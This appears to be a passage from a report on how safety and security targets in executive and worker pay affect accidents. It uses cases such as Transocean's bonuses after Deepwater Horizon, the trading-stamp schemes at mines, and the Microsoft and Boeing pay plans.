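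In 2009, safety performance determined 20% of Transocean executives' bonuses, financial results 70% and the delivery of new rigs 10%. The safety portion combined the recordable injury rate, a score for the potential severity of incidents, and a count of dangerous dropped objects. A death could override the result, and after four workers died that year, the compensation committee cancelled the executives' bonuses entirely. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, quoted the company's explanation that the cancellation would increase the incentive to prevent "future fatal accidents".

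For 2010, the committee raised the weight of safety to 25% and split it equally between the injury rate and the severity score. It set the injury target at 0.73 cases per 200,000 hours, a 5% improvement on 2009. The actual rate for 2010, the year of the blowout, was 0.74.

In an August 2011 letter to SEC staff, Transocean (2011) explained how the committee converted the rate into pay. The payout was 100% of the target amount for meeting the target rate exactly and 75% for a rate 10% worse, with a straight line between them. The rate of 0.74 was 1.4% worse than the target of 0.73, which gave a payout of about 97%. The severity score was 7% better than its target, which gave about 135%. Allowing for rounding, the average of the two is the 115% that Transocean reported. On the formula alone, the executives would have received more than their full target for safety in a year when 11 people died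 on one of the company's rigs.

The committee set the injury-rate half of the safety payout to zero because of the deaths and left the severity half unchanged, which reduced the payout from 115% to 67.4%. The figures below come from the proxy statement that reported the bonuses (Transocean, 2011).

| Measure | Weight | Target | Result | Contribution, as % of target bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | 12.5% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0, after the committee's cut |
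| Potential severity score | 12.5% | 38.0 | 35.4 | about 17 |
| Cash flow measure | 50% | $1.05 billion | $226 million | 0 |
| Net spending on new rigs | 10% | $685 million or less | $792.6 million | 0 |
| New business software | 15% | launch date, training and reliability | at or near the maximum on each | about 28 |
| Total | 100% | | | 44.8 |

The software project contributed more to the executives' bonuses than safety did. Transocean reported the project's payout as 173% of target, but its own scale and the 44.8% total both imply about 187%.

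Barr wrote that Transocean's safety statistics ignored the 11 deaths. By the company's definition, the injury rate did include work-related deaths, but it counted each as one case, the same as a cut that needed stitches. Transocean also calculated a severity score by giving every incident a number for the harm it could have done and adding up the numbers. It is harder to explain why this score beat its target despite the rig explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company based its severity ratings for safety on types of personal injury, with separate scales for environmental and operational damage. The bonus target of 38 may also have been lenient. Transocean's internal goal for 2009 was a potential severity rate below 30, which was stricter if it was the same measure.

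The executives lost little pay over the deaths. The committee's cut removed about 12% of each executive's target bonus. Chief executive Steven Newman's total bonus was $374,062, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011), which implies that he lost about $100,000. That was less than 2% of his pay for the year, which the Associated Press valued at $5.8 million. In February 2011, the committee raised his annual salary from $900,000 to $1.1 million, an increase of about twice the amount cut from his bonus.

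Transocean's proxy statement described an "exemplary statistical safety record" and "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". After public criticism, the company conceded that the wording may have been insensitive. Days later, Newman and four other executives donated more than $250,000 of their bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, Claims Journal (2011) reported. They kept most of their bonuses, which totalled $898,282 by Barr's count.

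SEC staff asked why the committee had withheld bonuses because of deaths in 2008 and 2009 but paid them for 2010. Transocean revised its explanation to say that the committee had also considered how executives performed after the accident. In November 2011, the staff again asked for data on past injuries and deaths, and a comparison of the Deepwater Horizon's severity score with those of about 130 other rigs, according to a letter from Transocean (2011). The company then proposed further changes to its account.

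In September 2009, before the blowout, Transocean's president, Newman, told senior managers that the company's leading safety indicators were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents. One indicator was the number of cards on which crew members reported safe or unsafe behaviour, and Transocean required a card from everyone every day. Some of the rig's crew told investigators that they hesitated to report colleagues, who might lose their jobs, and that safety meetings focused on the number of cards instead of their content, so paying executives for more cards would hardly have improved safety.

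The 2010 bonus shows that a catastrophe barely affected the payout under the formula. The bonus could not have caused the blowout, because the committee decided the payout afterwards. The evidence that pay affected decisions about the well is weaker. According to Claims Journal's summary, a presidential commission concluded that decisions by BP, Transocean and the contractor Halliburton that saved time and money had led to the explosion, but people make such decisions for many reasons besides a bonus. The Chemical Safety Board said only that a company without process safety indicators "may be rewarding" performance that weakens its control of major hazards. The cancellation of bonuses for 2009 was a much harsher penalty than most companies impose, and the blowout followed within months, but one accident is little evidence of how well a penalty deters.

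### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, maintenance workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel head of the reactor vessel. The damage nearly breached one of the three barriers between the fuel and the environment, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), investigated why its staff had missed the corrosion for years. Its root cause team concluded that management had established "a focus on production" and done the minimum that regulators required, which led people to accept equipment in poor condition. In slides from September 2002, FENOC (2002) added that its programme for correcting faults had dealt with symptoms instead of causes.

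The NRC's own task force concluded in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that the NRC, the plant's owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on earlier experience with leaks and corrosion. It also found that the owner had not given safety problems proper attention and that the NRC had not put together what it already knew about the plant.

Neither the company's root cause statement nor the task force's three conclusions mention pay. Managers may have focused on production because their bonuses depended on it, but they had other reasons too. A reactor earns nothing while shut for inspection, and a manager who keeps it running may be promoted whatever the bonus formula. The findings show that managers cared about production but not whether the company paid them for it, so Davis-Besse is the weakest of the three cases as evidence about bonuses.

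Afterwards, the company agreed to keep the reactor shut until it had replaced the head and improved the plant's safety culture, and the regulator fined its owner more than $5 million. At a meeting transcribed by the NRC (2002), the company's new chief operating officer described a reorganisation that had added oversight and created his job. The NRC (2004) later checked whether the company had fixed the organisational and human performance problems behind the damage, and in a related inspection the NRC (2004) reviewed the plant's tools for monitoring its safety culture. With so many changes at once, any later improvement would be weak evidence for the effect of a single change, including a change in pay.

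### Why accident reports cannot isolate the effect of pay

Investigators study sites where accidents have happened, so finding the same bonus plan at many of them does not show that the plan makes accidents more likely. Suppose that 80 of 100 refineries pay bonuses like those at Texas City, and that over some period 5% of refineries have a major explosion regardless of how they pay bonuses. Four of the five refineries that explode will have the Texas City bonus, even though it makes no difference. To learn whether the bonus matters, someone would also have to study the 76 refineries that had the bonus but no explosion, and the 20 that paid people differently. The same problem limits the lessons from Boeing, Pacific Gas and Electric and Wells Fargo, whose pay plans also drew scrutiny after serious failures.

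Some evidence suggests that the incentives in these cases were common. Auditors who visited North Sea drilling operations in 2012 and 2013 found that performance measures often focused on drilling progress, with little or no mention of controlling the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that penalties for falling behind were common practice. The Baker panel thought that weaknesses in process safety were not limited to BP. Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported, after the New York Times obtained a confidential report, that the nuclear operators' own safety institute had warned that putting production ahead of safety could be a wider problem in the industry.

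If many companies reward speed and low costs and few have a catastrophe, such rewards are not enough on their own to cause one. They could still double the risk, like the shortcut in the earlier example, and a handful of investigations would not reveal the increase.

Investigators also know that an accident followed, which changes how they interpret ordinary documents. Before the Macondo blowout, the leader of BP's wells team questioned whether a million-dollar procedure on the well had been necessary and asked, "How does this get us to sector leadership?" That looks reckless after 11 deaths, but it would have looked like an ordinary budget argument if the crew had finished the well safely.

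The best evidence in these cases comes from people who wrote before the accident, such as the BP team that worried about incentives in 2004 and Newman in 2009, because hindsight could not have influenced them. But investigators picked their remarks out of thousands of pages because of what happened later. They had no reason to search the files of companies without an accident, where similar warnings may be just as common.

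## Interviews and workplace experiments on safety bonuses

Accident investigators mostly see companies where something has already gone wrong. For *Risky Rewards* (2015), Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen of the Australian National University studied bonuses at 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals and mining, most of them large multinationals. They read company documents and interviewed the senior people who best understood the bonus schemes. At some companies, they also asked senior managers how they responded to the schemes. They chose the companies to cover a range of arrangements, not at random, and had no data on national oil companies, so their findings show what can happen under these bonuses but not how often it does.

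### What managers said moved them

The companies paid annual bonuses to people at many levels. The target bonus was often a percentage of salary that rose with seniority. Part of the bonus usually depended on group results, such as profit, production and injury figures, and part on the person's own performance. Several companies also had financial gates, so people could lose their bonuses in a poor year for profit however safely they had worked. A performance agreement set out each manager's goals, but supervisors judged performance overall instead of scoring it against the agreement.

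The largest share of a bonus that Hopkins and Maslen had seen tied to safety was 30%, in BP's 2012 scheme for its top executives. That share depended on leaks and spills as well as recordable injuries. After the Texas City explosion, the Baker panel had similarly recommended that BP make a significant proportion of refinery managers' and supervisors' pay depend on process safety.

Many people in these industries dislike the idea that money might influence decisions about safety. Maslen and Hopkins (2014), in *Do incentives work?*, concluded that bonuses affect managers' priorities anyway, because they also satisfy a need for approval and recognition as a valuable contributor. Managers often receive a bonus after a boss evaluates their work, so a large bonus feels like praise and a small one like criticism. If so, even a safety target worth 2% of pay could change what a manager does, provided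 the boss takes it seriously.

Daniel Pink, a writer on motivation, argues that job satisfaction motivates people more than money does. At least one company in the study was persuaded by his work to drop parts of its bonus system and rely instead on conversations that started with the chief executive and continued down through managers. Hopkins and Maslen replied that much of the research on monetary rewards doesn't account for the praise or criticism that comes with a company bonus.

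Irwin and Colton's *Should health and safety performance be incentivised by a bonus?* (2021), a recruitment firm's summary of the book, describes another company that put safety into the bonuses of its finance and commercial managers. Those managers began to focus on safety, and other staff noticed because finance controlled the budget. One participant said, "if a finance person says that safety comes first, people believe it". This is a participant's impression rather than a measured fall in accidents, and people are often poor judges of what motivates them or their colleagues.

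Later interviews were less favourable to safety bonuses. *Rewarding safety performance* (Chadwick-Jones, 2022) describes interviews with senior leaders from 27 companies in high-hazard industries. Leaders from 26 of the companies said the bonuses had harmful effects, especially that incidents went unreported. About 85% of the oil and gas companies tied bonuses to safety results, compared with roughly 20% of those in aviation and nuclear power. Such bonuses are therefore not the only way to manage catastrophic risks.

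The same team then interviewed 48 employees from every level of a multinational energy company. Part of their annual bonus depended on recordable injuries and on releases of hazardous material. Nearly all thought this part of the bonus had no tangible effect on safety. Many did not understand how it was calculated, and the measures covered the whole company, so no single site could do much to change the result. Still, quite a few wanted to keep safety in the bonus because it signalled that safety mattered alongside profit.

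These employees' experience may be consistent with what Hopkins and Maslen found among senior managers. A company-wide injury rate gives a plant operator almost nothing to act on, whereas a senior manager can pay for more inspections and has a boss who will ask about them. The energy company removed recordable injuries from its bonus and kept the measure of hazardous releases, as a step towards ending the practice.

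### Advice on process safety targets

Maslen and Hopkins advised that companies that pay managers for financial results should also pay them for preventing major accidents. In their book, they considered four ways to draw attention to major hazards: deferring bonuses for some years, rewarding good results on indicators of catastrophic risk, rewarding senior managers for their own work on major hazards, and rewarding people who report problems that could lead to disaster.

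Their advice applies only if the company pays financial bonuses. In a 2024 interview with IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, Hopkins said that pressure and financial incentives to work faster and cut costs inevitably lead to shortcuts and biased risk assessments. As in the multitasking model, a company could respond by weakening those incentives instead of adding a safety target to offset them.

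If a company wants a process safety target, leaks are much easier to track than explosions. Texas City, for example, was having about 40 hydrocarbon releases a year. If releases happen independently, the yearly count would usually vary by chance between about 28 and 52. A fall to 20 would therefore mean something had changed, although staff might only have stopped logging small leaks.

### Trading stamps at two mines

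The evidence on workers comes from an experiment as well as from interviews. *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance* (1987), by David Fox, B. L. Hopkins of the University of Kansas, and Anger, described a scheme at two dangerous open-pit mines, a uranium mine at Shirley Basin in Wyoming and a coal mine in the Navajo area of Arizona. Fox designed the scheme while working as a safety engineer at the Wyoming mine, and the mining companies paid for the research.

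Workers received trading stamps, which they could exchange for household goods, for every month in which they had no injury that needed a doctor's care or made them miss a day's work. They received more if everyone under the same supervisor also avoided injury, and workers in riskier jobs earned more. At first, a worker in one of the most dangerous jobs at Shirley Basin could earn 1,400 stamps a month, so earning the 20,400 stamps needed for a gas barbecue took about 15 months. A committee also awarded between 500 and 25,000 stamps for adopted safety suggestions and for acts that prevented accidents.

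An injured worker lost the individual award for one to six months, depending on how many days of work they missed. Workers also lost stamps for damaging equipment. Anyone who failed to report an accident or injury lost a month's stamps, and the rest of their group lost the group award for a month. These small prizes mattered to families. When the safety director left the stamps out of eight pay envelopes as a test, one worker's spouse drove more than 50 miles to collect them.

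| | Shirley Basin | Navajo |
|---|---|---|
| Start of scheme | 1972 | 1975 |
| Length of record under the scheme | 12 years | 11 years |
| Days lost to injury at the end, compared with before | about 11% | about 2% |
| Lost-time injuries after two years, compared with before | about 15% | about 32% |
| Average yearly cost of accidents before (1970 dollars) | $294,000 | $367,696 |
| Average yearly cost during the scheme (1970 dollars) | $29,000 | $38,972 |
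| Savings per dollar spent on stamps | $18 to $28 | $13 to $21 |

The staggered start helps to rule out a cause that affected both mines in the same year, but other explanations remain. Lost-time injuries at Shirley Basin were already falling before the scheme began. Both mines also adopted the scheme because their records were very bad, and such records tend to improve somewhat by chance. However, neither mine returned to its old level in more than a decade. Before the scheme, one mine lost about eight times as many days to injury as the national mining average, and the other about three times as many. Over the last ten years of the scheme, both were far below the average.

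Fox and colleagues thought the fall in lost days reflected a real drop in the severity of injuries, since an injury that keeps someone off work is hard to hide. But workers lost one month's award for missing two days and six months' awards for missing eleven, and the group could not earn its award again until the injured person returned. Some of the fall may have come from injured people returning to work early.

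The repair bills are better evidence than the injury reports, because miners might hide a minor injury more easily than damage that needs repair. Reduced equipment damage accounted for 80–90% of the savings. The maintenance departments recorded the repairs, and outside auditors checked them. The scheme probably prevented accidents, but how much it reduced injuries is less certain. Both mines already had extensive safety training, so stamps might achieve less without it.

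The benefits of incentives may fade over time. *Evaluating the effects of safety incentives on worker safety behavior control* summarises earlier studies, most of which found that financial rewards worked better than other kinds but steadily became less effective. The mines may have avoided this partly by raising the awards each year to keep up with the prices of goods.

### Whether rewards hide injuries

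Suppose each member of a ten-person team receives $100 if nobody reports an injury this month. A worker who reports a cut hand costs the other nine $100 each and has to face them the next day. The usual objection to such bonuses is that they reduce injury reports more than injuries. Hopkins and Maslen add that managers can reclassify an injury so that it no longer counts towards the bonus.

There is little direct evidence. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, reviewed studies published between 2001 and 2011. Six of them evaluated safety incentives, and all six had limitations that prevented general conclusions. Only two examined injury reporting, and neither found an effect. Lauver and Lester (2007) studied rewards for safe behaviour, so their study did not test the objection to rewards for low injury counts. Brown and colleagues (2005)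 studied such rewards but relied on nurses' impressions of how often people in their workplaces reported injuries.

GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials, several of whom said that rewards for low injury counts may discourage reporting. They thought this was most likely when the injury was minor, the reward was large, or the whole team could lose its reward. Researchers usually cannot compare a company's injury log with its workers' medical records, so they cannot easily identify workers who did not report injuries. The closest evidence GAO found concerns a penalty rather than a reward. Morantz and Mas (2008) studied drug testing after accidents at a large retail chain and found signs that it discouraged workers from reporting minor, easily hidden injuries.

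Two studies did not find an effect, but they are too weak to offer much reassurance. The experts' explanation is plausible, and leaders at many companies have described the same problem from experience. Customers can add to the pressure. GAO estimated that 38% of contract manufacturers whose clients had asked for their injury rates rewarded workers for low counts, compared with 13% of those whose clients had not.

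The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, permits these rewards with conditions. ISHN's *OSHA issues enforcement directive on safety incentive disincentive programs* quotes an earlier memo in which OSHA warned that tying managers' bonuses to low injury rates may increase unlawful discrimination against workers who report injuries. In 2013, according to GAO, OSHA also barred rewards for low injury rates in a programme that exempts small employers with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections.

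*Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (Stille, 2018) gives OSHA's present interpretation. Under it, employers may always reward workers for reporting hazards and near misses. They may also give prizes for injury-free months, or judge managers on their unit's lack of injuries, if they take adequate precautions to ensure that employees feel free to report. When the reward is large, a written promise not to retaliate may not be enough. Stille suggested adding rewards for identifying hazards, training on the right to report, and a way to check whether employees are willing to report.

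### Rewarding reports and precautions instead

A company that pays for hazard reports gives workers a reason to speak up. Hinze (2002), one of the six studies in GAO's review, found lower injury rates with rewards for safe behaviour, such as suggesting improvements, but no effect from rewards for low injury counts. GAO did not consider any of the six studies strong enough to generalise from. Companies that reward safe behaviour may also be better run in other ways, which could explain their lower injury rates. Lauver and Lester found that rewards for safe behaviour had no effect on reporting.

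At Transocean, the number of daily safety cards mattered more than their content, but the mines paid for safety suggestions only when management adopted them, so a pointless suggestion earned nothing. Paying for completed repairs would work similarly, provided someone checked them. Recognition may also work better for groups than for individuals. *Practices, preferences, and understandings of rewarding to improve safety in high-risk industries* (Houette and Mueller-Hirth, 2022) found a preference for collective recognition over individual rewards. If a group were recognized for reporting hazards instead of winning a prize for having no injuries, its members would not have the same reason to hide an injury.

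A company also has to keep one incentive from cancelling out another. If workers earn vouchers for reporting leaks while their manager earns a bonus for having fewer leaks, the manager has a reason to discourage the reports. The company could instead pay the manager based on how quickly the plant repairs the leaks workers find.

### What carries over to executives

The mine experiment supports the general claim that even small rewards can change how carefully people work, but it is much weaker evidence of how an executive would respond to a safety target. Miners received the stamps every month for avoiding accidents that they could partly control, and a careless miner might be the one who got hurt. An executive usually receives one bonus a year, which rewards the safety record of thousands of other people but rewards profit much more. The mines' scheme also targeted ordinary injuries and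 damaged machinery, which, unlike refinery explosions, happened often enough for workers to learn from them.

Executives are also tempted to hide bad results, and they have more ways to do it than a worker who conceals one injury. They can choose who classifies every injury in the company, or outsource the dangerous work.

Rewards for precautions may suit executives better than they suit miners, because executives control maintenance budgets and shutdown schedules. A board could pay a refinery chief for completing inspections on time and have an outside engineer check a sample of them. None of the studies GAO reviewed tested such a bonus on executives, and the interviews cannot show whether it would prevent explosions.

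## How companies have written safety into executive pay

Chadwick-Jones's interviews suggest that safety bonuses are much more common in oil and gas than in aviation or nuclear power. It is harder to find out how much pay depends on safety, since most of the companies Bebchuk and Tallarita surveyed did not disclose how much pay depended on social and environmental goals.

Microsoft and Boeing disclose more. Both changed how they pay executives after public failures, Microsoft's in computer security and Boeing's in building aircraft, so their boards had good reason to give the new targets a real effect on pay.

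### Microsoft and security

In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud email service and read the messages of senior US officials. A few months later, hackers linked to Russia got into the accounts of Microsoft's own executives. A US government review board concluded that the company could have prevented the first intrusion. Microsoft started a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, and announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on security.

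Microsoft's bonus formula for fiscal 2024, which ended that June, had no separate category for security. According to the company's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* (2024), 70% of the chief executive's bonus depended on preset financial goals and 30% on an assessment of operations. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to depart from the formula and pay him less to reflect his own responsibility for security. He received a bonus of about $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay for the year was still $79.1 million, according to the German news article *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*.

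Microsoft made security its own category in fiscal 2025. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) says that security made up 10% of Nadella's bonus, the same share as products and customers, and as culture. His target bonus was $7.5 million, three times his $2.5 million salary, so security was worth $750,000 at target. The independent directors scored it at 140% on a scale that ran to 200%, which raised the amount to $1.05 million.

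| Part of Nadella's bonus | Weight | Score | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 35% | 96% | $2.5 million |
| Operating income | 35% | 138% | $3.6 million |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Products, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1.2 million |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1.2 million |
| Total | 100% | 127.4% | $9.555 million |

The company reported total pay of about $96.5 million for the year, so security determined roughly 1.1% of it.

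To explain the 140%, Microsoft credited Nadella with a security programme that had used the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers and made measurable progress on all six of its parts. It also cited a new programme for sharing intelligence with European governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Most of these are precautions, which are suitable to reward when the risk is something like a major breach. But Microsoft published no target for any of them, so shareholders cannot tell what would have earned 100% or 60%. The explanation also left out the number and severity of breaches, and engineers' time measures effort rather than results.

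For the other top executives, the assessment of operations made up half the bonus. Microsoft published only one combined score for each executive, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their bonus the finance chief or the head of sales stood to lose over security.

Nadella's share award was much larger, with a target value of $50 million, and had no security target. It depended on growth in four kinds of revenue over three years, and then on total shareholder return (share price gains plus dividends) compared with the rest of the S&P 500. Revenue from Xbox games and services had a weight of 15%, or $7.5 million, ten times the amount tied to security. The comparison with the S&P 500 could multiply the award by 0.75 to 1.5, which would take away up to $12.5 million or add up to $25 million if the revenue results were exactly on target.

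The intrusions may have lowered Microsoft's share price a little, but not enough to reduce the number of shares its executives received. The award that Microsoft made in fiscal 2023 measured shareholder return from July 2022 to June 2025, a period that included both intrusions. The company's return reached the 80th percentile of the index, just enough for the maximum multiplier, and executives received 161.52% of their target shares.

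Microsoft's October 2026 proxy statement put Nadella's pay at $90.6 million, about 6% less than the year before (Constantin, *Microsoft nominates Stripe’s Collison to its board and trims Nadella’s pay*, 2026). The article attributed a lower cash bonus to a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue. However, Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* gives a cash bonus of $10.3 million, which is higher than the previous year's. Weak gaming revenue may only have kept the bonus from rising further. Total pay fell because share awards dropped from $84.2 million to $77.5 million.

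### Boeing and the quality of its aircraft

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. Boeing's annual executive bonus had been based partly on safety and quality measures since 2021, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

After the accident, Boeing gave safety and quality much more weight in its bonus plan. Boeing's *2025 Investor Update* (2025), a presentation for shareholders, sets out the plan for 2024. In the commercial aircraft unit, 60% of the bonus score depended on operations and 40% on financial results. In each of the defence and services units, operations counted for 25%. Boeing also narrowed the operations part to safety and quality. The measures included employee safety, rework (fixing work done wrong the first time) and "traveled work", meaning unfinished jobs that move down the production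 line with the aircraft. Executives who worked across the whole company received the average of the three units' scores, so about 37% of their score depended on safety and quality.

Boeing's commercial unit scored 0% for 2024, its defence unit 0% and its services unit 56%, for an average of 19%. David Calhoun, who had stepped down as chief executive that August, received no bonus, and the top executives in the plan received 14% of target on average. The result was severe, but it is hard to say how much of it was a penalty for poor quality, because the year was also bad financially, with a long strike, and Boeing did not split the commercial unit's zero into its financial and safety parts. The company-wide formula gave 19%, so it does not by itself explain why Calhoun received nothing.

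Boeing also cut the value of its March 2024 share awards by 22%, to match the fall in its share price since the accident. This mostly prevented a windfall rather than penalizing executives. Boeing sets each award as a sum of money and converts it into shares, so without the cut, the lower price would have given executives more shares. Reducing the sum by the same percentage as the price kept the number of shares the same.

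The second change was a real condition that let Boeing reduce the performance shares, which made up 55% of the award, if the company did not finish two product safety tasks by the end of the year. The reduction could be 25% or the whole payout, according to *Share-Based Compensation and Other Compensation Arrangements*, a note on Boeing's share plans. On an award of $17.5 million, the target Boeing later set for its new chief executive, performance shares would be worth $9.6 million, and a 25% cut would cost the executive $2.4 million.

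Boeing kept both the heavy weight on safety and quality and the condition on shares for one year. For 2025, it replaced the separate unit scores with a single company-wide score, based 80% on financial results and 20% on safety and "execution" (meeting deadlines for new aircraft and other programmes). Stephanie Pope, who runs the commercial unit, had a target bonus of about $2 million in 2025. About $400,000 of that depended on safety and execution together, whereas $1.2 million would have depended on safety and quality under the 2024 weights.

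Boeing's share awards for 2025 had no safety condition. The company dropped performance shares that year because it thought the business was too unstable to set realistic three-year targets. It gave executives ordinary shares and options instead, and the options had value only if the share price rose by more than 20%. In the earlier example of a heavily indebted firm, options like these made a bad gamble attractive. But Boeing's executives could also reason that the share price would not recover unless the company built better aircraft.

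The new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had a target bonus of $3 million for 2025 and received $3.93 million. Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) breaks down the 131% score. Free cash flow contributed 76 points, revenue 40, earnings per share none, and safety and execution 15 against a target of 20. Ortberg therefore received $450,000 for safety and execution, compared with $600,000 at target.

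Even that smaller sum was probably not a penalty for poor safety. Boeing listed all its shortfalls, such as late certification of new 737 models, under execution, and listed only achievements under safety. One of these achievements was a recordable injury rate of 1.54 against a target of 1.6. At a company with 100,000 full-time workers, chance alone would move such a rate by about 5% either way, more than the gap between the target and the result. Boeing employs more people, so its range is somewhat narrower.

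The quality measures are better suited to aircraft. Boeing developed six of them with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, including rework hours per aircraft, parts shortages and the amount of unfinished work on aircraft leaving the factory. But the compensation committee gave the individual goals no fixed weights and reached its score through what Boeing called a "holistic review". The published results are also hard to reconcile. In the proxy statement, Boeing reported a 60% reduction in rework across the aircraft programmes. In the investor update, it reported a 30% reduction in rework for the 737 and 787, and gave 60% as the average fall in traveled work since March 2024. Boeing may have confused the two measures in the proxy statement.

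The 20% weight arguably understates how much of Boeing executives' pay depended on quality. After the door panel accident, the FAA capped 737 MAX production and used the quality measures to judge whether Boeing was ready to build more. It agreed to a higher cap in late 2025. More aircraft meant more revenue and cash, which together made up 60% of the bonus. In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the regulator had made careful work and output help each other, at least while the cap was in place. A company without such a regulator could not count on the same effect.

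The accident also reduced pay through older share awards. Performance shares granted in 2023 required $15.5 billion of free cash flow over three years. Boeing instead used up $11.8 billion, which it blamed mainly on slower production after the accident, the 2024 strike and losses on fixed-price contracts. The shares paid nothing, and the committee did not adjust the result. Microsoft's executives lost nothing comparable because the intrusions did not stop the company from selling cloud services.

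### Mines, railways and reactors

Mining companies have sometimes withheld an executive's whole bonus after deaths. In November 2015, a dam at the Samarco iron ore mine in Brazil, which BHP owned jointly with Vale, collapsed and killed 19 people. BHP paid its chief executive, Andrew Mackenzie, no annual bonus for that financial year, and his total pay roughly halved to about $2.2 million. By comparison, Transocean deducted less than 2% of its chief executive's pay after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

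Norfolk Southern, a US railway, made safety part of its executives' bonuses after one of its freight trains derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023 and officials burned off toxic vinyl chloride from the damaged cars. Its chief executive, Alan Shaw, nevertheless received about $13.4 million for 2023, over a third more than the year before. Some of that rise was routine, since Shaw had become chief executive only in May 2022. Nobody died in the derailment, so a bonus based on deaths or injuries to staff would hardly have changed. A railway's bonus plan therefore needs to include a measure of train accidents as well.

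US nuclear operators use inspectors from outside the company. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams regularly visit and rate each plant. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs the operator money even if nothing has gone wrong. Some operators have also used the ratings in managers' bonuses.

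This resembles the inspections that economic theory recommends for rare disasters. The inspectors have engineering expertise that most compensation committees lack, and they do not work for the executives they rate. But the institute keeps its ratings confidential, so shareholders and neighbours of a plant cannot check them. The inspectors can also miss problems. The institute had existed for more than two decades when workers found the hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse.

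### How much was at stake, and who decided

The table compares the Microsoft and Boeing plans. For Boeing, it applies the 2024 weights to a $3 million bonus, the target the company set for Ortberg in 2025.

| | Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | Boeing, 2024 | Boeing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the target covered | Security | Safety and quality | Safety and execution |
| Share of chief executive's bonus | 10% | about 37% | 20% |
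| Value at target | $750,000 | about $1.1 million | $600,000 |
| Amount paid for it | $1.05 million | none (no bonus paid) | $450,000 |
| Whole bonus if it had scored zero | $8.5 million, or 113% of target | not applicable | $3.48 million, or 116% of target |
| Safety condition on new share awards | none | yes, on performance shares | none |

Nadella and Ortberg would each have collected more than a full target bonus even with a zero for security or safety, because both plans added the parts together and their financial results were good enough to make up for it. A gate or a modifier would have prevented that. Boeing does have a modifier. Its directors can multiply each executive's bonus by an individual score between 0% and 120%, which takes account of safety and quality. For 2025, they gave every top executive 100%, partly to reinforce a "one-team approach", so the modifier did not distinguish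 executives who had improved quality from those who had not.

The two largest deductions for a chief executive among these cases, at Microsoft in 2024 and at BHP, were far larger than the usual weighted target would have allowed. Nadella gave up about $5.5 million in a year when Microsoft's formula had no security category. Under the category Microsoft then added, he could have lost at most the $750,000 he would have earned at target, or slightly more counting the chance of a high score. A board that can depart from the formula can base the deduction on the size of the failure, while a 10% weight limits how much it can deduct.

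But an executive deciding whether to postpone a repair cannot know whether the board will use that power. Microsoft's board acted after the intrusions had become a public embarrassment, and at Nadella's request. If the failure had attracted less attention, or if Nadella had not offered, the board might have deducted nothing. A written condition is more predictable. Boeing's executives knew in advance which two tasks they had to finish in 2024 and roughly how much pay they would lose if they failed.

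In nearly all of these schemes, directors decide the result using information that comes largely from management. Microsoft's independent directors considered Nadella's self-evaluation and the views of his senior executives. Boeing's committee received progress reports directly from Ortberg during the year. Boeing has a stronger outside check than Microsoft, because the FAA follows the same quality measures and can refuse to let the company increase production. The nuclear institute goes further than the FAA and makes the judgement itself.

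Both companies score safety or security once a year, but the risks can last much longer. Airlines fly an aircraft for decades, and a flaw in software can go unnoticed for years. Even Boeing's condition on its three-year performance shares required only that staff finish two tasks within the first year. For 2026, Boeing brought back performance shares, tied to cash flow and shareholder return. It also requires executives to keep a fifth of their award for two years after it vests, which makes five years in all. The award loses value if the share price falls during that time, but it has no safety target.

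Boeing's clawback policy can recover pay from earlier years. Unlike the SEC's rule, it covers misconduct and negligence that compromise the safety of the company's products. The board would still have to show that a particular executive was at fault, and if that executive changes jobs, the new employer may make up the loss. When Boeing hired a new finance chief, Jesus Malave, in 2025, it gave him $7 million in cash to offset shares that his previous employer, Lockheed Martin, clawed back. Boeing does not connect that clawback with safety, but a new employer could compensate an executive who lost shares over an accident in the same way.

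## Statistical studies of pay, safety and non-financial targets

Microsoft and Boeing changed far more than their bonus formulas, so nobody can tell from their results what the formulas achieved. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of pay by comparing hundreds or thousands of companies. Most studies of non-financial targets cover environmental and social goals in general, and only a few match executives' pay to injury records.

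### Companies rewrite pay plans after things go wrong

A simple comparison of companies with and without safety targets would probably make the targets look harmful, because they are most common in industries where the work is more dangerous regardless of how executives are paid. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, found ESG targets in the pay plans of all 23 energy companies in the S&P 500, but at fewer than half of the companies that sell cars, clothes and other non-essential consumer goods.

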